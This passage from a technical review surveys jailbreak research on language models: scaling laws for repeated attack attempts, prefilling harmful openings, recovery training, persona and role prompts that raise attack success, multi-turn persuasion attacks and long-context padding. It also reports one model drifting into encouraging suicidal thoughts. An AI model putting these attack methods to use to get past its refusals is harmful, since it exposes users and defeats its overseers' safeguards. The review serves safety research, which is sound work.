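A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns a rate of zero to a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts, though the true rate might be one in 500. Feng and colleagues also compared two attacks and found that the one with the lower success rate on the first attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks or models based on single attempts may therefore reverse when attackers can try again.

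Forecasts like these need data on how the requests differ, because the overall average does not show how many very hard ones there are.

### Does a strong prompt change the law?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, asked what happens when an attacker combines repeated attempts with an optimised string. Without a string, or with a weak one, the share of requests that held out against *k* attempts fell as a power of *k*:

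share holding out ≈ *C k*^(−ν).

With a strong string, they found an additional exponential factor:

share holding out ≈ *C k*^(−ν) e^(−μ*k*).

Both formulas follow from one assumption about the safest requests. Each request has some probability of getting a safe answer on a single attempt, and across all requests this probability has an upper limit, e^(−μ). The exponent ν describes how thinly the requests are spread just below that limit. If the limit is 1, then μ is zero, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and the result is the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived.

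If the string lowers the limit to 0.99, then μ is about 0.01, and even the safest request produces a harmful answer about once in 100 attempts. With ν = 0.3 and *C* = 1, 45 percent of requests have produced no harmful answer after 10 attempts, compared with 50 percent under the plain power law. After 100 attempts, the figures are 9 percent and 25 percent, and after 1,000, they are about 6 in a million and 13 percent. The exponential factor makes little difference until *k* approaches 1/μ, and then it dominates.

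Halder and colleagues use a model from the physics of spin glasses to explain how a string could have this effect. Spin glasses are magnetic materials in which the interactions between atoms conflict at random, so they have many stable arrangements and no clearly best one. In the researchers' simplified language, a text is a string of tokens that each have the value +1 or −1. The prompt sets random interactions between the tokens, which give every possible text an energy, and texts with lower energy are more likely. The likely texts form separate clusters, or basins, and the researchers label some of the most probable basins unsafe.

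The optimised string acts like a magnetic field that pulls the text towards the unsafe basins. In a weak field, some prompts still lead almost entirely to safe basins, and the power law still holds. In a strong field, every prompt has some probability of leading to an unsafe basin, which gives the exponential factor. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* treats short strings as a weak field and long ones as a strong field, and reports broadly consistent behaviour across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two methods of making strings and two sets of requests.

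The spin glass shows that a system of competing basins can satisfy the assumption about the safest requests. It does not show that language models are such systems, and the two formulas would follow from the assumption without the spin glass. An exponential factor is not evidence of basins either, because anything that gives every request a minimum chance of success would produce one.

The effect also depended on the model. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B bent sharply away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. They conclude that the effect depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. That is plausible, but a small but nonzero μ would also keep the curve close to a power law. If the safest request yielded a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the exponential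 factor would barely change the curve until the number of attempts reached the thousands. The comparison cannot show whether the stronger model follows a different law or the same law with a later crossover.

### A barrier for each request

Marco Biroli disputes both the power law and the crossover in *Escaping Alignment*. Resistance averaged over many requests looks like a power law over a limited range, but Biroli argues that the exponent keeps rising and that the exponential crossover appears because the test set is finite.

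His model treats a jailbreak as an escape over a barrier, again in the manner of physics. The probability that one answer is harmful is

*p* = e^(−α − η/*T*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Here α is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, η is a second barrier that changes at random with each variant of the request, and *T* is the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens. Five numbers describe a model under a given attack: the mean and spread of α across requests, the mean and spread of a parameter that governs η, and the correlation between the two.

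For repeated attempts with one answer each, these reduce to a single effective barrier for each request, equal to minus the natural logarithm of its average success rate. A barrier of 3 means success on 5 percent of attempts, and a barrier of 7 means 0.09 percent. Biroli assumes that these barriers roughly follow a bell curve. A bell curve thins out too fast at its upper end to produce a power law, so very hard requests are rarer than Schaeffer's or Feng's formulas imply. The share of requests with no success yet therefore falls faster and faster on logarithmic axes as attempts accumulate.

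Biroli fitted the barrier model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the language model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the developer's fine-tuning raised the average effective barrier from 0.72 to 4.40, which lowers a typical request's success rate from about half of attempts to about 1 percent. Fine-tuning also increased the spread of the barriers from 0.32 to 1.76, and a wider spread makes failure averaged across requests more gradual.

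The main test was a forecast for two of the five models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 400 requests. After fitting the five numbers to 100 variants of each request, Biroli predicted the share of requests for which none of up to 10,000 variants would succeed. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. The forecast extrapolated less than the increase from 100 to 10,000 variants suggests, because the fit used 300 answers to each variant, or 30,000 per request, and so already contained evidence about quite rare successes. But Biroli's model also did better than the Beta distribution on requests left out of the fit, and with stricter judges.

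The drifting exponent is the stronger evidence against a fixed power law. On Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 variants to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A stricter judge gave lower values, but they rose just as steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining resistance in this range, so one unusually resistant request cannot explain the drift.

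Biroli explains the exponential crossover in the same way as the example with two groups. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the refusals of the others have failed, the average follows that request, whose resistance falls exponentially with repeated attempts. If this is right, the crossover should come after more attempts in a longer list, which is more likely to contain a very hard request. Biroli tested random subsets of the 400 requests, and the crossover did come later in larger subsets.

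The crossover also depends on the judge. On Qwen2.5-3B, it came at about 100 variants under the lenient judge used for most of the results, but Biroli's model puts it at about 20,000 under the stricter judge, beyond the range of the experiment. For the 20 hardest requests, Biroli read 97 answers that only the lenient judge had flagged and found that two were harmful. The lenient judge wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of the answers to these requests, which gave even the hardest of them a minimum apparent success rate. In Halder and colleagues' formula, such a minimum makes μ larger than zero.

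These results show that a finite list and an imperfect judge can each produce an exponential crossover, but not that either produced the one Halder and colleagues reported. Biroli tested random noise and, on one language model, random typographical changes, but he did not test optimised strings. He says his model does not cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step. A strong string might really give every request a minimum chance of success, which random noise need not do.

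### Which measurements would decide

The accounts agree closely over the range that most experiments cover. The table below gives the share of requests for which every attempt would fail under three of them. The barriers have a mean of 4 and a spread of 2, and the power law gives the same shares as the barrier account at 10 and 100 attempts. The last column adds a minimum success rate of 0.1 percent per attempt to the power law.

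| Attempts | Power law | Bell curve of barriers | Power law with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| 100 | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 0.5% | 3 in a million |

After 1,000 attempts at each of 400 requests, the model would still have refused about 57 requests every time under the power law, 26 under the bell curve and 21 with the minimum. Those differences are large enough to rule out the power law, but not to separate the other two. After 10,000 attempts, the expected numbers are 26, two and none, but even when two are expected, there could easily be none by chance. More attempts on the same 400 requests would therefore not settle the dispute between Biroli and Halder and colleagues.

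A longer list of requests would help more. Researchers could apply the same optimised strings to 400, 4,000 and 40,000 requests of similar kinds and see where the exponential part begins. If it begins at about the same number of attempts each time, the string probably does set a minimum. If it begins after more attempts as the list grows, the crossover comes from the length of the list. Researchers would have to check the successes on the hardest requests, because the judge's error rate would otherwise look like a fixed minimum.

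Researchers could also test Halder and colleagues' assumption without relying on the shape of an average, by directly measuring the success rates of the hardest requests with and without the string. Ordinary sampling is too slow for this. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders could use it on Llama-3.2-3B but not on the GPT model in the comparison.

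Testing many requests cannot prove that a minimum success rate exists. If none of 400 randomly chosen requests has a success rate below some value, up to about 0.75 percent of all such requests could still lie below it, at 95 percent confidence. Some requests may also never succeed. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four kinds of attack by the computation they use, and fitted a curve that rises exponentially towards a ceiling. If that ceiling is below 100 percent, some requests never succeed however long the attack continues, which is incompatible with both a power law and a bell curve of barriers.

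## How the model's own text keeps a changed state going

The forecasts for repeated attempts assume that each attempt starts fresh, but within one conversation, everything the model writes joins its context and affects what it writes next. Entrenchment is a model's tendency to stay in a changed state because its context contains text consistent with that state. It could turn one harmful sentence into a whole harmful answer, or one harmful answer into a series of them. There is fairly good evidence for this within a single answer, but much less across turns.

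### Removing the original cause

A jailbreak that stays in the context can keep working regardless of what the model writes. If a model complies ten times in a row after being assigned a role, the role alone may explain all ten answers. To find out whether the model's own answers contribute, a researcher has to remove the role, or outweigh it with contrary text, and see whether the model goes back to refusing.

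Suppose the log-odds of complying with a plain request are −4, and a jailbreak adds 6. The table gives the probability of complying with the next request if the model's earlier compliance adds 0, 3 or 6 to the log-odds.

| Context | Adds 0 | Adds 3 | Adds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Jailbreak, no earlier answers | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Jailbreak and earlier compliance | 88% | 99% | 99.97% |
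| Earlier compliance, jailbreak removed | 2% | 27% | 88% |

While the jailbreak is in place, the model nearly always complies in all three cases. The effect of the earlier answers becomes visible only when the jailbreak is removed and those answers stay in the context. Starting with an empty context doesn't test this, because it removes the answers too. The model's parameters have not changed, so an empty context restores the original behaviour in every case.

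### Shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They took harmful answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and compared the predictions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after safety training, token by token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens but much less after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the models continued it much as they would have before safety training.

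Such training can still look thorough when measured by the likelihood of a whole harmful answer. If it makes the first token a million times less likely, the whole answer becomes a million times less likely, even if the model's predictions after that token stay the same. The answer's negative log-likelihood rises by 13.8, but this total doesn't show that all the protection is in the first token.

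Refusals also depend heavily on their opening words. The researchers supplied the first words of a refusal to models that had not been trained to refuse. With the most effective wording, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. The models' pretraining text contained enough refusals for them to complete one, so refusal training only has to make them start one.

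Starting a harmful answer for a model can lead it to continue that answer instead of refusing. Some interfaces let a developer write the beginning of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, the chat version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 42.1 percent of the requests, compared with almost none without prefilling. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0 percent, so most of the rise came from the first five.

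This comes close to the removal test. The context contained only a plain request and the start of a compliant answer, so no jailbreak could explain why the model continued. However, another model had written the harmful text. The experiment shows that text in the position of the model's answer can sustain compliance even when the model didn't write it.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how models are trained. People who write example refusals don't start them halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always refuses at once rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

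### Why the later tokens might learn so little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a further explanation based on how training adjusts a model. They say a model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if it predicts the next token with near certainty once it has been given enough of each text. Formally, for any small ε > 0, there must be a position after which the model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

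Training on an example answer raises the score of each token in it in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.99 for a token at 1 percent and 0.001 for one at 99.9 percent. If the model is almost certain, before this training, how a refusal will continue once it has begun, the later tokens contribute almost nothing, and training mainly changes the opening.

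This first update barely changes the later predictions, so the next update is also concentrated on the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove that this pattern lasts for a given number of steps if the steps are small enough. The proof covers both ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and direct preference optimisation.

They checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For untrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5 for both kinds of answer. This supports the general idea that models settle into whichever answer has begun.

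A probability of 0.5 does not support the theorem, which needs probabilities close to 1. At 0.5, the push is 0.5, and even a token the model gave zero probability would get a push only twice as large. A long refusal also has far more later tokens than opening ones. With ε at 0.5, the proof's central inequality holds for any prediction, so it places no limit on what the model learns from the later tokens. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a "soft" version of the property, and argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings would be acceptable.

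The opening could also dominate because the training examples begin alike. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1 percent of its answers with one of two stock phrases. If the training examples are as uniform, their effects on the opening tokens add up, while their effects on later, more varied tokens partly cancel. Neither paper tests this. The explanation based on missing training examples needs no assumption about certainty and seems the safer of the two.

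### Redirecting a refusal

Lyu and colleagues found that when a short stretch of harmful text interrupted a refusal, the model usually continued from the harmful text rather than resuming the refusal it had started. When the harmful text was 25 tokens long, Llama-2-7B failed to return to refusing in 76.6 percent of cases. The rate was 75.3 percent when the same amount of harmful text came at the very start of the answer, so starting with a refusal gave no measurable protection.

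The most recent text therefore seems to matter much more than the total amount of text on each side. Similarly, a safe demonstration protected against many-shot prompts mainly when it came last.

Both teams trained models to recover from a harmful start. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 256 examples, half of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When the model's answer began with 40 tokens of harmful text, the rate of harmful answers fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. Performance on ordinary instructions hardly changed. Attacks using optimised strings, which the training examples did not include, succeeded 18.4 percent of the time on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5 percent.

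Lyu and colleagues put the harmful text inside refusals instead. For each training example they tried 32 positions, chose the one where the model most favoured continuing the harmful text over restarting a refusal, and trained it to return to the refusal from there. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B:

| Further training | 25 harmful tokens midway | 100 midway | 25 at the start | 100 at the start |
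|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from the start | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from midway | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Further training on ordinary refusals barely helped. Training the model to recover from a harmful start only partly protected it against harmful text inserted midway, but training on midway interruptions worked fairly well against harmful starts too. Both kinds of recovery training used 50 harmful tokens, and models trained either way still failed more than a fifth of the time when a response began with 100. On Gemma-2-9B, the failure rate with 100 tokens at the start was 29.2 percent after training on interruptions and 22.6 percent after training on harmful starts.

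The midway training also lowered the success rate of optimised strings on 200 HarmBench requests from 34.5 to 2.5 percent. However, the baseline was the original Llama-2-7B, so some of the gain may come from additional refusal training of any kind. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In the interruption tests, an attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of the listed refusal phrases. Nonsense would therefore count as a success, and a model that apologised and then helped would count as safe.

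### Bringing a refusal back midway

Longer harmful openings defeat recovery training more often. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens. After a 500-token opening, a version of Gemma-2-9B with Qi and colleagues' recovery training still refused 58.1 percent of AdvBench requests, while the ordinary version refused 0.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused more often than most models, but its refusal rate was below 25 percent after a 100-token opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It proposes training a model to assess the request in writing before answering, and reports that the effect of this training spreads over the assessment instead of the first few tokens.

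Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found a way to restore refusals without further training. Special markers in a chat model's context show where the assistant's turn begins. Inserting these markers again partway through a harmful answer made well-trained models stop and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95 percent of the time, even with 500 tokens of harmful text still in its context.

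The harmful text therefore kept the model in its changed state only while the text was part of an answer still in progress. The markers may work because almost every refusal in training comes directly after them, which would make them a strong cue to refuse.

The information needed for a refusal also seems to survive. A simple classifier using the model's activations at the inserted markers distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier did much worse at the last token of the answer. In a distilled DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, inserting the markers was less effective at producing refusals, but the classifier still detected nearly all the harmful answers. Models whose refusals had been weakened by fine-tuning could likewise still detect harm without reliably declining to help.

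### From one turn to the next

Refusals can also persist from one answer to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with three open models, placing similar unsafe requests next to each other. On one set of requests, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent after complying, a gap of 57 percentage points. The gap was 59 points on a second set. The equivalent gaps were 14 to 33 points for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and 12 to 13 for false answers.

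Much of this gap may come from similarity between neighbouring requests rather than from the earlier answer. If both requests are about weapons, for example, a model may refuse both on their merits. Simhi and colleagues therefore ran a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, using only requests that had appeared both after a refusal and after a compliant answer. On one set, the model refused 44 percent of the time after a refusal and 27 percent after complying, a gap of 17 points. On the other, it refused 17 and 12 percent of the time, a gap of 5 points. These gaps are smaller than the earlier ones, which suggests that similarity between requests accounted for most of the effect, though the comparison is rough because the earlier figures are averages over three models.

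The carry-over was much weaker in conversations that jumped between topics. Simhi and colleagues conclude that earlier answers influence later ones mainly when the conversation is coherent. But shuffling the topics also means that neighbouring requests no longer tend to be equally harmful, so the result would be much the same if earlier answers had little influence even in coherent conversations.

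They also compared the models' average activations when refusing and when complying, and found a wider angle between the two than for the other behaviours. Across models and sets of questions, wider angles went with stronger carry-over (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a geometric trap. The correlation does not show that the angle causes the carry-over. In the shuffled conversations, the carry-over shrank while the angles stayed about the same, which is evidence against a causal link.

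### Drift over longer conversations

Models can move away from their usual character over many turns. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, as they played up to 275 characters. The researchers used the difference between the average activations for these characters and for the default assistant as a direction, and tracked conversations along it. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along this direction reduced the harm.

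The user adds new text at every turn of these conversations, so they do not separate entrenchment from the user's influence. Coding sessions stayed stable, which suggests that a long run of the model's own text is not enough to cause drift. Conversations between copies of a model come closer to isolating entrenchment, since no person is involved. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds.

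Drift can also change what a direction in the activations represents. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. The changes affected information relevant to the conversation and mostly did not affect general knowledge. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A monitor built on the first turn may therefore give wrong results on the twentieth, and the belief model's assumption that sensitivity to steering is fixed may not hold in long conversations.

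None of this shows that harmful compliance usually builds up over many turns. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to use persuasion over up to five turns and tested it on four open models with 543 requests. Between 63 and 71 percent of the requests succeeded on the first turn, which was roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of all those that eventually succeeded. Most of the later turns therefore only continued a conversation in which the model had already complied.

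Among requests that had failed on the first turn, the second turn succeeded for 34 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, 44 percent on Gemma-2-9B, 67 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 76 percent on Mistral-7B. The second-turn rate should be lower than the first, because the easiest requests have already succeeded. It was higher only on Mistral, up from 63 percent. Some pressure may have accumulated there, or the attacker may have used information from the first reply.

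The early successes partly reflect how Feng, Wu and colleagues trained the attacker. They divided its reward for a success by the turn number, so a success on the fifth turn earned a fifth as much as one on the first. Without this discount, successes came later and the attack worked slightly less often. An attacker that starts with harmless questions and escalates slowly could show a different pattern. But a high success rate over five turns does not by itself show that five turns were needed.

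### Does the state outlast its cause?

In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user repeatedly insists on a wrong answer to a factual question and then takes it back. The study tested seven open models on two sets of questions. On the harder set, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 9 percent without pressure, 92 percent under pressure, and still 75 percent after the user asked it to ignore what had come before.

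By a strict standard, asking the model to start afresh restored the original behaviour in only two of the 14 combinations, and a retraction by the user also worked in two. Asking the model to check its own answer worked in three, replacing the history with a neutral summary in 11, and deleting the history in all 14. In five combinations with large effects, deleting all but the mildest pressure reduced the wrong answer's excess probability only from 46 percentage points to 28, while deleting all the pressure reduced it to zero.

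Strong enough contrary text could outweigh the history. Adding trusted evidence after the pressure raised accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 percent, but this evidence came from the benchmark's own answers and so largely revealed the correct answer.

This is weak evidence of entrenchment, because a retraction does not remove the original claims from the context. The history also contained both the user's insistence and the model's replies, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment also did not involve refusals.

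A software fault in a personal assistant led to a cleaner test. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and its system prompt gave it the name and character of "Paul". The fault removed this part of the prompt after the first turn but left the conversation intact. Fraile Navarro (2026) reproduced the fault on purpose in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* When a person had already talked with Paul at some length, the model stayed in character for at least the next reply in all 20 trials. When the earlier conversation was only a single automated status check, all 10 trials showed some failure, and in 8 of them the model treated Paul as someone else. Restoring the prompt brought the character back every time.

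Here the original instruction was gone, and the text it had produced seems to have kept the character going. The effect was easy to break, and it did not depend on slow accumulation, since 15 status checks did no more damage than one. It may also be weaker than it looks, because the 20 trials counted visible failures, and in another version of the experiment, ten assistants that showed no confusion about Paul all identified themselves as Claude when asked. The person's half of the conversation also remained in the context, so the model's own words may not be the only cause.

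None of these experiments removes a jailbreak after it has worked and then checks whether the model's own harmful answers keep it complying with new requests. A direct test would delete the jailbreak and compare the model's compliance with those answers left in the context and with neutral text in their place. Many-shot results hint at the likely outcome, since a handful of invented compliant answers never worked on Claude 2.0. If a model's own answers have about the same effect as invented ones, a few of them would do little to keep a well-trained model complying once the jailbreak was gone.

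## Brittleness: large swings from context without harmful examples

Brittleness means large changes in refusal caused by small or irrelevant changes in the input. For example, giving a model a personality in the system prompt or filling an agent's context with hundreds of pages of irrelevant text can change refusal rates by tens of percentage points. Unlike a compliant answer already in the context, these changes don't resemble the answer an attacker wants. Their effect is hard to explain if text can move a model towards compliance only by being evidence for harmful behaviour.

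### Weak, steady and brittle models

A model is brittle if attacks succeed much more or less often after a change that should not affect the prompt's strength. Such a model may resist almost every attack in the configuration that testers use and fail often in a slightly different one. If an attack succeeds on 96 percent of requests whatever the system prompt, the model is weak but not brittle. Brittleness also differs from a threshold effect, which testers find by making the prompt stronger.

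In practice the two are easy to confuse, because any model near its breaking point will look brittle. Suppose that some irrelevant text happens to raise the log-odds of complying by 2:

| Log-odds before | Probability of complying before | Probability after | Under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.2% | Still refuses |
| −4 | 2% | 12% | Still refuses |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | Switches to complying |
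| 4 | 98% | 99.8% | Still complies |

The disturbance is the same size in each row, but a tester would notice it only near the breaking point, where either answer is likely. An unstable refusal rate may therefore mean only that an attack has already brought the model close to that point. Irrelevant text that shifted the log-odds by 8 or 10 would be more worrying, because the model might then comply with requests it almost always refuses. A tester cannot distinguish these cases from attack success rates alone.

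### Personalities and job titles

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. They tested three attack methods on seven open models. They prepared attacks on 50 harmful requests with each model in its default state, then sent the same attacks after each of five system prompts, which were short character sketches based on the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology. Without an attack, no model complied with any request in any state.

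The results below are for an attack that refines a string of text using the model's token probabilities.

| Model | Default success rate | Lowest with a personality | Highest with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |
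| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

The attack succeeded often on Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna, and its success rate changed little with personality, although a rate near 100 percent can hide a large shift in log-odds. Llama-2-7B would have passed a test in its default state, where the attack succeeded on 1 of 50 requests, but with a conscientious personality the attack succeeded on 29. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B looked equally weak by default, but the personalities lowered the success rate by at most 16 percentage points for one and by as much as 52 for the other.

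Rates also fell sharply in some cases. With a different attack, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 54 percent by default to 2 percent when the prompt gave the model an agreeable personality. This prompt is somewhat related to safety, because it tells the model to be a "moral compass" and do the right thing. But the conscientious prompt describes someone cautious who considers the consequences of their actions, and it raised the rate on Llama-2-7B from 2 to 58 percent.

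Everyday job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "English Tutor" and "Backend Engineer", and tested them on the two Llama 2 models with the string attack. On the 7B model, all 15 raised the attack's success rate, from 2 percent to between 10 and 86 percent. On the 13B model, which started at 14 percent, the rate ranged from 4 to 64 percent. With a data analyst role, the rate was 74 percent on the smaller model and 12 percent on the larger one. Since all five personalities and all 15 roles made the smaller model less safe, the presence of such a system prompt may have mattered as well as its content.

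The attack had probably already brought Llama-2-7B close to complying. The main experiments used greedy decoding. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead raised the default success rate from 2 to 20 percent, so the model must have been refusing many requests only narrowly. If the log-odds of complying follow a bell curve across requests, these two rates imply a mean of about −1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. Raising the mean by about 1.6 would be enough to produce a 58 percent success rate under greedy decoding, whereas converting 2 and 58 percent directly to log-odds would suggest a shift of 4.2. The lower estimate is rough, because it treats complying as a single choice and because the 2 percent rate is only one request out of 50, but it shows that a modest shift could have caused the whole increase.

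Results from other sets of requests fit this reading. On the larger set of 520 requests that the 50 came from, the conscientious prompt had almost the same effect, raising the rate from 1.5 to 53.9 percent. On two other sets, the same attack failed against Llama-2-7B in every state. The model looks steady on those requests, presumably because the attack never brought it near the breaking point.

The effects were also systematic. When the researchers tested ten paraphrases of each personality prompt on Llama-2-13B, differences between the personalities accounted for about 74 percent of the variance in success rates, and differences in wording for the rest. Wording still mattered, since the agreeable prompt gave a success rate of 6 percent in its original form but averaged 18 percent when paraphrased. Some personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack,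 but this finding is less informative because a change in one request out of 50 was enough to count.

Park and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Llama-2-13B. They trained a probe to separate successful attacks from failed ones, using the model's activations just before it answered, and treated the result as an axis related to the refusal direction. Each state's average position on this axis correlated at 0.94 with its attack success rate. However, they had trained the probe on outcomes from the same states, so states with more successful attacks would tend to score higher anyway. The correlation fell to 0.61 when they applied the axis to the 15 role prompts, which is a fairer test. They do not claim that position on the axis causes refusals to fail.

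All seven models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) tested newer but even smaller models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. Its 15 system prompts covered personality traits, harmless roles and, unlike those of Park and colleagues, some openly adversarial roles. On average, a prompt moved a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 4.5 to 12.7 percentage points, but it reversed the decision on 9 to 18 percent of individual requests. The second figure is higher because a prompt can make a model accept some requests it used to refuse and refuse others it used to accept, and these changes cancel out in the refusal rate.

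Qwen3.5-4B refused 94 percent of the harmful requests with no personality assigned, but assigning personalities still changed its decisions on 9 percent of them. Two of the three models changed their decisions more often on harmless requests than on harmful ones, reversing up to 21 percent. The prompts therefore disturbed refusal in general, as well as making some attacks easier. Neither study included a large commercial model, so the size of these effects in the most widely used systems is unknown.

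### Contexts full of irrelevant text

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, often accumulate long contexts. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. They padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens, which were random or came from fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that any failures would come from the padding.

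Random padding moved refusal rates in different directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks with no padding and about 40 percent with 200,000 tokens, but its refusal rate fell again at 800,000. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and refused much less often at 200,000 tokens. The paper's abstract gives its final rate as about 10 percent, while the results section describes it as half the original. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first and then much more often near its limit of 128,000 tokens. GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in these tests.

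A lower refusal rate did not necessarily make an agent more dangerous. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it was too impaired to complete harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, so its extra refusals are hard to interpret as better safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. The agents also refused some tasks only after they had started using tools, and for Grok in particular, the share of these late refusals grew with padding. By then an agent may already have gathered information or taken an action that it should have declined.

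In chat models, irrelevant text can make an existing attack more effective. In many-shot experiments by Kim and colleagues, attack success depended more on prompt length than on the number of demonstrations. They also filled prompts with harmless questions and answers, placeholder Latin, or one exchange repeated many times. On Llama models, harmless exchanges gave higher attack success rates than harmful ones at every length. Most of these prompts opened with a role-play instruction, so the filler may have made that instruction more effective but been unable to overcome a refusal on its own.

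The same researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Harmful demonstrations raised the success rate and harmless ones did not, as the accumulation theories predict. After tuning, the model resisted harmful demonstrations better but became more vulnerable to harmless ones. In this model at least, the vulnerability to harmless demonstrations seems to come from instruction tuning.

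The effect of length varies by model. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, a 2026 paper on tasks such as translating harmful text, lengthened the text while barely changing its meaning. This made little difference to Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave many more harmful responses, but only when the text approached the maximum input length.

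### Intent that the model has to infer

A request can also change form while keeping its meaning. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, presented 100 harmful requests to 15 models. The context stated the harmful request outright in the control condition, while in the others the request became clear only when the model combined information from several places. The final question was always neutral. The researchers also varied how much text from unrelated books surrounded the relevant information. They counted an answer as safe unless a judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the harmful request.

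| Unrelated text | Safe answers when the request was explicit | Safe answers when the model had to infer it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
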